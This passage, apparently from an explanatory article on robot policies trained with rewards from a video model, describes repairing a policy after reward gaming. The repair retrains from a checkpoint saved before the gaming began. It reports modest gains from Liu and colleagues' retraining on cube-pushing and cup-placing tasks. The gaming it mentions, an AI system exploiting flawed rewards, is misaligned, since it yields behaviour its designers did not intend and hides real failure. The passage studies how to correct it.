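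The policy usually needs repair too, since it has already learned from the wrong rewards. The safest choice is to retrain from a version saved before the gaming began, or from the original policy if it is unclear when the gaming began. Liu and colleagues added real attempts by their trained policy to the video model's data, then restarted policy training from the version that had learned only from demonstrations. Success at pushing the cube rose from 12 of 30 trials after the first round to 16. On a second task, picking up a cup and putting it on a plate, success rose from 11 of 30 to 15. These gains are too small to be conclusive with so few trials, but the new policies were also more precise in the example videos.
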